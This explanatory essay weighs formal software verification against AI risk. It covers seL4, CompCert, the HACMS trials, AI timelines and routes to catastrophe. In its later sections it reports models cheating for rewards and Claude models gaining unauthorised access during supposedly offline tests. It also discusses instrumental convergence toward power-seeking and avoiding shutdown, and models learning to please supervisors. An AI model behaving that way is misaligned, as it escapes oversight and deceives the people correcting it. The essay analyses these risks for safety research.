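# Verified software and the choice between an AI pause and a catastrophe

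## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program matches a precise description of its behavior. Verified software comes with such a proof, which a machine has checked. Computer scientists have written correctness proofs since at least the 1960s, but the work mostly stayed in research groups because even a small program could take experts years. Some people who worry about advanced AI now argue that if AI becomes capable fast enough, and nobody pauses its development, operating systems, cryptography and power-grid controls will need correctness proofs to survive attacks by AI. Their argument depends heavily on what a proof about a program can guarantee.

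People usually gain confidence in a program by testing it. They run it on some inputs, check the outputs, and assume that untested inputs would have gone the same way. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, roughly 18 billion billion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would take more than 500 years to try them all. The problem is worse in real systems, and in one the size of Amazon Web Services, one-in-a-million events happen every second. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) quotes engineers there who found testing inadequate for subtle design errors because the number of states their code could reach was "astronomical".

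A proof that software is correct is a chain of logical steps showing that the code, called the implementation, meets its specification, a precise formal statement of what the program must or must never do. The proof starts from the text of the program and covers all inputs at once, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle without anyone measuring one. A proof checker is a program that mechanically accepts or rejects a proof. The proof tools Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle each contain one.

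Logicians compress all this into a short formula:

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

Here S is the program and φ (phi) is the specification. The part in brackets reads "S satisfies φ", and the whole reads "P proves that S satisfies φ". There is no symbol for "correct" because a program can only be correct relative to a specification, which somebody has to choose.

### A worked example

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. Debian's *max.c*, an example file from a verification tool called Why, contains this version in the programming language C:

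```
int max(int x, int y) {
  if (x > y) return x; else return y;
}
```

A suitable specification makes three demands for every x and y:

- result ≥ x
- result ≥ y
- result = x or result = y

The proof has two cases. If x > y, the function returns x, which is at least x because it is x, at least y because x > y, and one of the inputs. If x ≤ y, the function returns y, which is at least x by assumption, at least y because it is y, and again one of the inputs. Any two whole numbers fall under one of these cases, so the specification holds for every pair, which would have taken five centuries to establish by testing. The University of Southampton's *Finding the Maximum* goes in the other direction and derives the code from the specification, using the same two cases.

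If the programmer had typed < instead of >, the proof would have failed. The function would return x when x is smaller than y, and "result ≥ y" does not follow from that. Many other questions fall outside the proof, such as how long the function takes, whether the compiler translates it faithfully into machine code, and whether the caller wanted the larger number.

If the specification no longer requires the result to equal x or y, it requires only that the result be at least as large as both. This looks reasonable, since the larger of two numbers always meets that requirement. But according to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a program that returns |x| + |y| also satisfies it (setting aside sums too big for the machine to store). Given 3 and 5, that program returns 8. Another program could ignore its inputs and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer.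 A proof checker would be right to accept a proof for either program, because both meet the specification as written.

A program can meet its specification and still be useless, in real software as well as in classroom exercises. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that no item in the output be larger than the item after it. A program that always outputs [0, 0, 0] passes until someone adds that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Xavier Leroy built a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and defined "verified" to mean that the compiler either reports an error or produces faithful code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) concedes that a compiler that always reports an error is therefore "verified, although useless".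 Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people care about. According to its guide, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, replaces the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free annotations.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

Proofs about real software run to tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, and nobody reads them the way a mathematician reads a paper. A proof can still be useful even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it, because checking a proof is far simpler than finding one.

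Leroy's compiler contains an example of the difference. At one stage it assigns variables to the processor's few fast storage slots. Two variables that conflict, typically because the program needs both at once, must not share a slot. Finding a good assignment is hard, so Leroy left it to ordinary, unverified code. A small checker, which Leroy did prove correct, then aborts the compilation if any conflicting variables share a slot. A bug in the unverified code can therefore, at worst, make the compiler stop.

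Proof tools apply the same division of labour to proofs. In Rocq, the user types high-level commands, the system expands them into a complete low-level proof, and a small kernel re-checks the result. This check does not depend on where the proof came from. Leroy describes proof-carrying code, in which a supplier ships a program with a proof and the customer runs the checker, so the customer does not have to trust the supplier. The supplier can be an AI model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that proof-writing is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again.

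One objection is that this only moves the trust somewhere else. The Computing Community Consortium raises this worry about security tools in general, which can be long, intricate programs with bugs of their own, and offers proof assistants (interactive proof tools such as Rocq) as the remedy. A proof checker is small, and the same checker serves every program, so experts can scrutinise it closely. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) note in *seL4* that Isabelle can also export its proofs for an independent checker. A proof tool can still have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement. And however good the checker is, a person still has to read φ, because an AI free to choose the specification could pick one that [0, 0, 0] satisfies.

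### What a proof leaves open

A proof closes the implementation gap, the difference between the specification and what the code does, but it does not narrow the specification gap, the difference between the specification and what people need in the real world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say a verified program has precisely the bugs that its specification has. They reply that a specification is shorter and simpler than the code (a third of the size, in their case), so people have a better chance of getting it right, and that verification also eliminates whole classes of bugs.

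Side-channel attacks exploit physical effects, such as timing or memory interference, that the specification does not model. An attacker can therefore learn a secret key by measuring how long a computation takes, even if the software's proof is valid.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold in practice, including the checker, the hardware and the specification. It varies by project. For the compiler, Leroy lists the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the parts nobody had yet verified, the tools that turned the proved compiler into a running program, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and most about the language definitions, because no theorem can show that a formal definition of C matches what C programmers mean.

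### What people verified by hand

Before AI could help, a few teams had shown that proofs about serious software were possible. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine all the software that runs on top of it. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps that privileged part as small as possible. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language.

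Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, a more detailed specification with its data structures and algorithms, and the C code. They then proved in Isabelle that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and never fails because of a malformed request from a program running on it, provided that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work as the team assumed.

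Verifying the kernel also uncovered 144 bugs in its code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work to adapt it to another processor. Many of the bugs were typos or misreadings of the specification, but plenty of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel. Of the 20 person-years, 11 went into the proof itself and nine into tools and libraries that others could reuse. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof down to the binary code that the processor runs and added theorems about access control and information flow.

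Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into processor instructions. Its central theorem is that the output behaves as the source program does, so long as the source program does nothing undefined. This matters for every other proof about C code, because a compiler bug can introduce errors into a verified program. The 2009 version comprised 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of them correctness proof, and took three person-years. Its output ran 12% slower than that of GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level. By 2018, CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years of work, according to course slides from Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

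Both projects helped persuade DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that aimed to use formal methods in vehicles and have professional attackers test them. Fisher and colleagues report that at the start, the attackers took over a small quadcopter in mid-flight. The researchers then rebuilt its software, with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code, and proved that the vehicle would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The attackers could not break in, even with six weeks and all the source code.

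In the next, harsher round, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, and gave the attackers full control of one compartment of the onboard computer. The attackers wrecked the camera software in that compartment but could not reach anything else. According to the seL4 group's account in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by February 2017 the team was confident enough to let the helicopter fly under cyber attack with a safety pilot aboard, and the pilot never touched the controls.

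According to the same account, most of the software on these vehicles had no proof at all. Much of the high-assurance code was written in a language that rules out memory errors, a much weaker guarantee than full correctness. seL4 kept the compartments separate, so a failure in unverified code stayed within its own compartment. The trials excluded physical tampering and radio jamming, and six weeks of failed attacks by skilled people is impressive but still only a test result.

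Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems:

| System | What it is | Size in lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 10,000 code, 480,000 proof | 13 |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 code and proof | 3 |
| FSCQ | File system | 24,000 code and proof | under 5 |
| certiKOS | Manager for virtual machines | 2,000 code, 18,500 proof | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC | Cryptographic functions | 407 code, 14,400 proof | not available |
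| RockSalt | Browser sandbox | 100 code, 10,000 proof | under 2 |
| Nucleus | Memory recycler | 6,000 code and proof | 0.75 |
| Quark | Web browser | 5,500 code and proof | 0.5 |

(The 13 person-years for seL4 leave out the work on reusable tools.) Apart from seL4 and CompCert, these were research prototypes.

Little other software has been verified since. Few people could do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. Proving things about existing code is also harder than writing code and proof together, and nearly all the software now in use was written without proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from admittedly thin data, that the effort grows with the square of the amount of code. By that estimate, if 10,000 lines take an optimistic eight person-years, the 40 million lines of the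 Linux operating system would take about 128 million person-years.

Software also keeps changing, and the proof has to change with it. One new feature in seL4 touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and Klein and colleagues spent about a person-year repairing it. Even when verified software is finished, developers may not adopt it. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified version of the protocol that protects web traffic, but most developers stayed with the unverified OpenSSL, partly because switching meant rewriting their applications.

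Kleppmann's explanation is economic. Each line of seL4's code needed 23 lines of proof and half a day of a person's time, and for most systems the bugs were expected to cost less than verification. Much of the cost of bugs falls on users, and Fisher and colleagues note that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. Kleppmann expects AI-written proofs to change the cost comparison by making verification far cheaper.

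## What is the conditional argument for verified software?

Kleppmann also expects AI to make proofs more useful, because people would not have to review all AI-generated code if it came with a proof that it was correct. Both predictions could come true even if there were no AI disasters. The conditional argument starts from the same fall in costs but also considers attackers. Its conclusion is that if AI progress is fast enough and there is no pause, the world will need verified software to avoid a catastrophe. A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowdown in developing more capable AI, by one developer, one country or many. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential services or permanent loss of human control.

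No single author seems to have published the whole argument that the choice is between a pause, a catastrophe and verified software. The version below combines arguments from people who each defend part of it, and some of them would reject other parts.

### The premises

1. If AI progresses fast enough, attackers will find and exploit flaws in human-checked code faster than defenders can fix them. (The attackers may be people using AI, or AI systems acting on their own.)
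2. Unless AI development pauses, critical code will face those attackers. Critical code is software whose failure could cause large-scale harm, such as operating systems, cryptography, power-grid control and the systems that run AI models.
3. Only a proof gives enough reason to trust code against such attackers, and critical code without one will fail.
4. Failures of critical code on that scale will cause a catastrophe.
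5. The same AI progress will make proofs about critical code affordable.
6. Work done now makes it more likely that verified software will be ready in time, at a price worth paying.

The conclusion is that people should start preparing verified software now, even if they are unsure how fast AI will progress.

The idea that AI attackers would outmatch defenders began as a prediction. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro expected that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would hack as well as the best human hackers. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can already find and exploit bugs easily, and the standard defences against cyberattacks no longer suffice. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* likewise argues for proving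 software correct instead of racing to patch each new flaw. Both companies stand to gain if people believe this, since Anthropic sells models that write proofs and Galois does verification for clients.

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) make the fullest case for premise 2 in *Provably Safe AI*, which also comes closest to stating the whole argument. They expect criminals and terrorists to obtain powerful hacking AI while existing security barely holds off human attackers. They doubt that a pause would last, because China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up while the United States paused. They also think restricting openly available models would fail, since any group could put a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a file-sharing network. Their version is therefore closer to a two-way choice that leaves out the pause.

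Tegmark and Omohundro also give the strongest defence of the premise that only proof is enough. Omohundro repeated the premise in an online discussion, calling formal models and provably secure designs "the only practical way" to be sure that software, cryptography, hardware and social institutions will withstand AI attacks.

Premise 4 has much weaker support. Goldhaber and Omohundro predict enormous social damage and upheaval, which could mean something well short of mass death. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is not difficult to imagine an AGI causing disaster by hacking critical infrastructure. They cite the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch, which they say was 00000000 for 15 years. The example is alarming, but being able to imagine a disaster doesn't show how likely it is.

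Many people, including some who never mention catastrophe, hold premise 5, that AI will make proofs affordable. Galois points to AI-assisted systems that have solved long-standing mathematical problems and turned prize-winning proofs into machine-checked ones. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers it hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but adds that knowing a system is formally verified does not give him much confidence in it.

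Premise 6, on preparing early, comes mainly from Goldhaber and Omohundro. They observe that societies tend to act on a threat only after it has done harm, and then demand protection quickly. An AI attack that took down a power grid or a financial system would create this demand, so they want plans ready beforehand. When they wrote, a prediction market put the chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026 at 29%.

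### From the only path to one layer of defence

In a paper subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI", Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that the AGI itself run as proof-carrying code, on hardware that could run nothing else. This is much more ambitious than building secure operating systems. AI could write the code and the proofs, but people would control the proof checker and make the final decisions about the specifications.

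Their argument for "only" begins with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic that is different from his more famous incompleteness theorems. It states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has only a finite number of states, so they argue that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be some way to make it unsafe. A sufficiently capable AI may well find that way, and will then exploit it if the AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.

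Gödel's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and nobody need have written it down. For a finite machine, this is clear even without Gödel, because checking every possible state would be a proof, though perhaps one too long for anyone to complete. A program that happens to have no flaws therefore has a proof, and it is exactly as hard to attack as a program whose proof has been written down. The theorem shows that safe systems are provable in principle, but it doesn't follow that people have to prove them.

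Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without explicit proofs. They reply that people would have to rely on it without knowing it was safe, and that a clever adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. This worry is reasonable, but it is much easier to dispute than a theorem because it depends on how much confidence people can get from testing, expert review and years of failed attacks.

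In May 2024 a larger group proposed guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs about an AI system's effects, using a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Goldhaber and Omohundro followed that summer with a proposal much closer to ordinary software. They imagined groups adapting Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025 to produce provably secure replacements from their existing code and documentation, until the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". This was far too optimistic. In October 2026 Anthropic still described most software as riddled with bugs. Goldhaber and Omohundro also reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years, which it now does.

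Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that provable infrastructure will eventually prevent runaway self-improvement by AI. They also make a smaller claim, that each addition to the "formally safe zone" makes an AI takeover harder, which could be true even if the larger plan fails. In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer by background, objected that proving a prediction market or a voting scheme works as designed would do nothing about AI-created bioweapons, and asked how the plan could then be an alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro answered that the modest goals were only a first stage, which later stages depended on.

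Tegmark has since emphasized software more. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, he promotes vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI produces both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. He also conjectures that as AI systems approach superintelligence, they will be able to export more and more of what they know as provably safe code. Vericoding is useful whether or not that conjecture is true.

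Other supporters of formal methods have given up on proving that an AI is safe. They treat verified software as one layer of defence among several, because a proof does not close the specification gap or rule out side channels. An AI that has escaped its developers' control might still break in, but this would be harder if the power grid and remote-login software had fewer vulnerabilities. *Proofs, Not Prayers* proposes an approach called scalable formal oversight. It still aims to avoid catastrophic fallout from AI, but it relies on "(mostly)" formal methods, which leaves room for other tools.

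The most modest version of the argument is about crime. As AI gets better at hacking, a teenager with a few hundred dollars might soon be able to carry out attacks that once required a government. Hospitals, banks and makers of medical devices can't always update their systems quickly, because of regulation, old equipment or the need to stay online. Verified software could relieve some of the pressure on them for a while. Proponents of this argument acknowledge that it would not solve AI safety in general.

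### Why the list of outcomes has to be complete

The fork at the centre of the argument fits on one line. Let F stand for fast AI progress, P for a pause, V for critical code with proofs in place, and C for a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the first four premises has to accept that

F → (P or V or C)

where the arrow means "if ... then". If progress is fast, nobody pauses and the critical code has no proofs, only catastrophe is left.

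This is reasoning by elimination. The conclusion that the world needs verified software follows only if a pause, a catastrophe and verified software are the only possible outcomes of fast progress. If a fourth outcome is possible, ruling out a pause and a catastrophe does not show that verified software is needed.

Other outcomes are easy to think of. Defenders might use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers reach them. Operators might disconnect power-grid controls from the internet and keep manual backups. Developers might keep the most dangerous models out of criminal hands for long enough. Attacks might also succeed constantly and cost a fortune without adding up to a catastrophe. Premises 3 and 4 exclude all of these outcomes, which is a strong claim. Someone who gives any of them a decent chance should reject the strict fork, though they may still think verified software improves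 the odds.

Verification is also a matter of degree. An operating system might be verified while the applications running on it are not, as with the helicopter in the HACMS trials. The strict fork leaves out a world in which people have verified a third of the critical code, which is probably the kind of world to expect.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

People who call verified software "the answer" to AI risk could mean any of the following:

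| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software is sufficient to prevent catastrophe | V → not C | One kind of catastrophe that it would not stop |
| Verified software is necessary if progress is fast and nobody pauses | (F and not P and not V) → C | One other way to get through safely |
| Verified software helps | C is less likely with V than without it | Evidence that proofs leave the risk unchanged, or raise it |

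The six premises do not show that verification suffices. "P or V or C" allows V and C to both be true, as they would be if every power station ran verified software and a terrorist released an engineered virus. Proving sufficiency would require showing that every route to catastrophe passes through systems with proofs, and that every specification covers what people need it to cover. Tegmark and Omohundro accept roughly this burden. For the engineered virus, they would require proofs of safety for the AI that designs the molecule, the chips that run the AI, the machine that makes the DNA and the drone that spreads the result. Such proofs would have to cover AI systems and physical devices, which goes far beyond verifying software.

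The necessity of verified software follows from the first four premises, so someone who doubts any of them would need another argument for it. But necessity isn't enough to justify preparing. Suppose that fast, unpaused progress would certainly lead to an engineered pandemic, whatever anyone did about software. Verified software would still count as necessary in the logician's sense, because there would be a catastrophe without it. But work on it would be wasted, because the pandemic would happen anyway.

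So the practical conclusion rests on the claim that verified software helps, which is fortunately the easiest claim to defend. It doesn't require that proof be the only source of trust, or that failing software always lead to catastrophe. It needs some chance that attackers will cause a catastrophe through flaws in code, and some chance that proofs will remove those flaws before the attackers arrive. (The effect could be negative, for example if a proof made an operator confident enough to connect a system that should have stayed offline.)

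Some critics of formal verification still support its use in software. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified tools and software.

### Accepting the argument without expecting fast progress

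Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, or who expects governments to agree on a pause, can still accept that if progress is fast and there is no pause, the world will need verified software. Similarly, a person can believe that a town will flood if the river rises five metres while also believing that the river will almost certainly not rise that far.

Someone can accept the conditional and still have no reason to prepare for fast progress, if they are certain that progress will be slow. But few people can justify that certainty about AI. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview, Irving also readily accepts that it could take 10 to 20 years, and hopes it will. Someone who thinks both timelines are possible has to plan for both.

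Goldhaber and Omohundro write that humanity must begin preparing immediately if the chance of AI as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution by 2030 is greater than, say, 10%. They don't explain why they chose 10%, and it is hard to see how one number could be right for every kind of preparation. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the preparation is, so it could be as low as 1% for an easy precaution and might be above 50% for a very demanding one.

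The speed of AI progress also affects more than one premise. If AI improves slowly, both the attackers and the cheap proofs will come later than enthusiasts expect. Someone who expects slow progress will therefore see less need for verified software and less chance of affording it. But some of the benefit does not depend on fast AI, because verified software would also prevent ordinary bugs and human break-ins. The balance between these effects depends on the case, and putting in some numbers helps to estimate it.

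### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance of fast AI progress without a pause. A person who thinks fast progress is unlikely could easily arrive at this figure, for example by giving it a 25% chance and giving an 80% chance that nobody would pause. Suppose also that, in that case, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by attacks on software, and that verified software would reduce this chance by a quarter. Then the reduction in overall risk is

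0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005

or half a percentage point. The risk of a software-driven catastrophe falls from 2% to 1.5%, so preparation prevents a catastrophe in one future out of 200. If the catastrophe would have killed ten million people, that is 50,000 lives on average.

None of these figures comes from evidence. They show how the parts of the argument combine, and what happens when someone disagrees about one of them:

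| Case | Fast, unpaused progress | Catastrophe in that case | Reduction from verification | Benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Fast progress less likely | 5% | 10% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Fast progress more likely | 40% | 10% | 25% | 1 |
| Catastrophe less likely | 20% | 1% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe more likely | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
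| Verification less useful | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Verification more useful | 20% | 10% | 75% | 1.5 |
| All three low | 5% | 1% | 5% | 0.0025 |
| All three high | 40% | 50% | 75% | 15 |

The highest result is 6,000 times the lowest, though a thoughtful person could believe any of the individual figures. The chance of catastrophe varies fiftyfold in this table, the usefulness of verification fifteenfold, and the speed of AI progress, which debates about AI tend to focus on, only eightfold. Two people who agree about AI timelines could therefore still disagree enormously about whether verified software is worth the money.

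Stronger versions of the argument use higher estimates. Someone who believes the strict fork puts the chance of catastrophe without verification at 100%, which gives a benefit of 5 percentage points if the other starting figures stay the same. Someone who believes verification is enough to stop software-driven catastrophes instead puts the reduction at 100%, which gives 2 points. A benefit of half a point requires neither assumption.

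The calculation leaves out what would have happened anyway. If proofs become cheap, companies may verify a lot of critical code without any encouragement. If, say, four-fifths of the benefit would come about that way, preparing now would add only the remaining fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. The same money might also buy more safety elsewhere, for instance through faster patching or manual backups for power stations. A benefit greater than zero is therefore a reason to consider verified software, but not enough to justify choosing it over the alternatives.

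### Which preparations can wait

If AI will soon make proofs much easier to produce, putting great effort into them today looks wasteful. A team that repeated the seL4 proof by hand shortly before AI could do it in a week would gain very little. Goldhaber and Omohundro themselves wrote that a team in 2024 might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process safely, when two years later an AI tool might produce a verified version in an afternoon, given a specification. They therefore advise preparing for future tools and putting less effort into building with current ones.

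Whether a job can wait depends on how long it will take once it starts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous attackers will arrive in four years and AI tools that write proofs quickly will arrive in three. Proving a certain program correct would take two years today and one week with the future tools. Waiting is better, since the team saves almost two years and still finishes with most of a year to spare. Now suppose that replacing the controllers in a power grid takes three and a half years, because the utility can shut down only a few sites at a time. If the work starts now, it will finish six months before the attackers arrive, but if it waits for the AI tools, it will finish two and a half years after.

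The new controllers need software that may not have been proven correct yet. The utility can still begin by choosing hardware that will accept verified software later and deciding what the software must do. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect replacing flawed hardware to be a much larger project than replacing flawed code.

Specifications also take a long time to write. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company, but their point fits the sorting program that always returned [0, 0, 0], where a faster prover would only have proved the same wrong specification sooner. Old software is harder to specify, since much of what a program is supposed to do may be recorded only in bug reports, old emails and the memories of people who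 have retired. AI can help draft a specification, but someone who understands the power grid still has to decide whether it is right.

Many of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro recommend are of this slow kind, such as libraries of reusable specifications, translation between proof languages, formal models of security, and small demonstration networks that governments could copy after a first serious AI attack. Some early proofs are also worth having. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a large collection of programs with specifications and proofs, which would help automated verification develop.

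Waiting also works only if cheap proofs arrive before dangerous attackers do, and nobody can be sure they will. In 2024 it was reasonable to hold off on large proofs for a couple of years. By October 2026 Anthropic had used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, so there is much less reason to wait for software of that kind.

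## Would rapid AI progress end in a pause or a catastrophe?

The conditional argument assumes fast AI progress, which is much easier to take seriously at the end of 2026 than it was when Goldhaber and Omohundro made their case in 2024. The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own research. If AI systems can do most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

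OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from people learning which tasks to give the agents.

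The agents' skills are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

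Completing more tasks doesn't prove that AI itself is improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the rate of improvement at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or a year's progress in a little over six months. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

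Some of the people building AI systems expect them to match human abilities very soon. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Shane Legg, another founder, said in November that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was above 50%, and provisionally put it at 65%. Irving's estimate of two to three years is for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

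Company founders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate, even though founders have obvious reasons to sound optimistic about their products. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts somewhat underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that whatever they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives two to nine years. This applies a rule of thumb well beyond the period it was based on, but even nine years is a short time to replace the software in a power grid.

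Irving's forecast depends mostly on whether AI will get good at "fuzzy" work, such as long-term planning and intuition, where nobody can check an answer automatically. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving expects this to happen without any great discovery. Companies see where their models fall short in everyday use, buy or generate data to fill the gap, and gradually move from tasks with clear answers to tasks without them. Irving thinks the fuzzy skills will lag behind the others, but not by years.

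### Three routes to a catastrophe

Rapid AI progress could lead to catastrophe by several routes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the default course of AI development is highly likely to end in catastrophe, and they name four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime makes its rule permanent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Neither list has a separate entry for the collapse of digital infrastructure, the route that verified software would most obviously affect.

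Someone could cause a catastrophe by using an AI model to engineer a disease. The model would have to be capable enough to help a person make a dangerous pathogen they couldn't make otherwise. That person would have to get past the developer's safeguards or find a model that had none. They would then need to obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it without getting caught, and the outbreak would have to spread faster than doctors could contain it.

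Some evidence supports the early steps. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to a critic. He says the company saw concerning results when it tested how much its models help with biological weapons, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for this purpose. Anthropic's safeguards cover only its own models, and an attacker needs just one sufficiently capable model without such safeguards.

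Loss of control starts with an AI's ability to plan, which developers want it to have. Planning means choosing intermediate goals that serve a final one. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any final goal, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. If training leaves a model with goals slightly different from the ones its developers intended, the model may therefore have a reason to gather power. Loss of control would also require that the model have the skill to do so and that people fail to notice or to stop it in time.

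Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, has offered a reason to worry less. As Reed summarizes it in the interview, developers mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for a model to benefit from taking over the world, so models won't learn to do it. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument", since a plan that takes years can consist of a week's planning followed by many jobs that each take less than a week. This is convincing about whether a model could carry out such a plan but less so about whether it would try, because Irving assumes that the model has somehow acquired a goal that lies years ahead. On that second question, Irving replies that developers have already seen models cheat to get rewards, and that nobody has a strong argument for why a model that cheats in small ways would behave well once it could do something much larger.

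A collapse of digital infrastructure would begin with AI finding flaws in software that many operators share. Attackers would have to exploit those flaws at many sites before the operators could patch them. The attack would also have to damage equipment or disable the systems needed for recovery, so that the outage lasted until people began to die in large numbers for lack of water, heating or medicine.

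AI has already broken into real systems on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The steps from a break-in to a catastrophe are much more doubtful. A blackout that engineers fix in three days can kill people, but it isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, and it's hard to say how often a blackout would become one. The routes to catastrophe could also combine, for example if someone attacked hospital computers during a pandemic, or if an AI broke into a data centre so that its developers couldn't shut it down.

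### Why a good record may not last

None of these catastrophes has happened, which is some evidence that developers can manage the risks. Irving thinks the evidence is weak because it all comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, since people will then struggle to tell good work from work that only looks good.

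Irving uses Go as a small example. If developers train a Go program only to beat one fixed, weak opponent, it learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a decent amateur, gets worse in the same way after playing too many beginners. A human supervisor could likewise become the weak opponent of a very capable AI, which would learn what satisfies the supervisor instead of what the supervisor wants.

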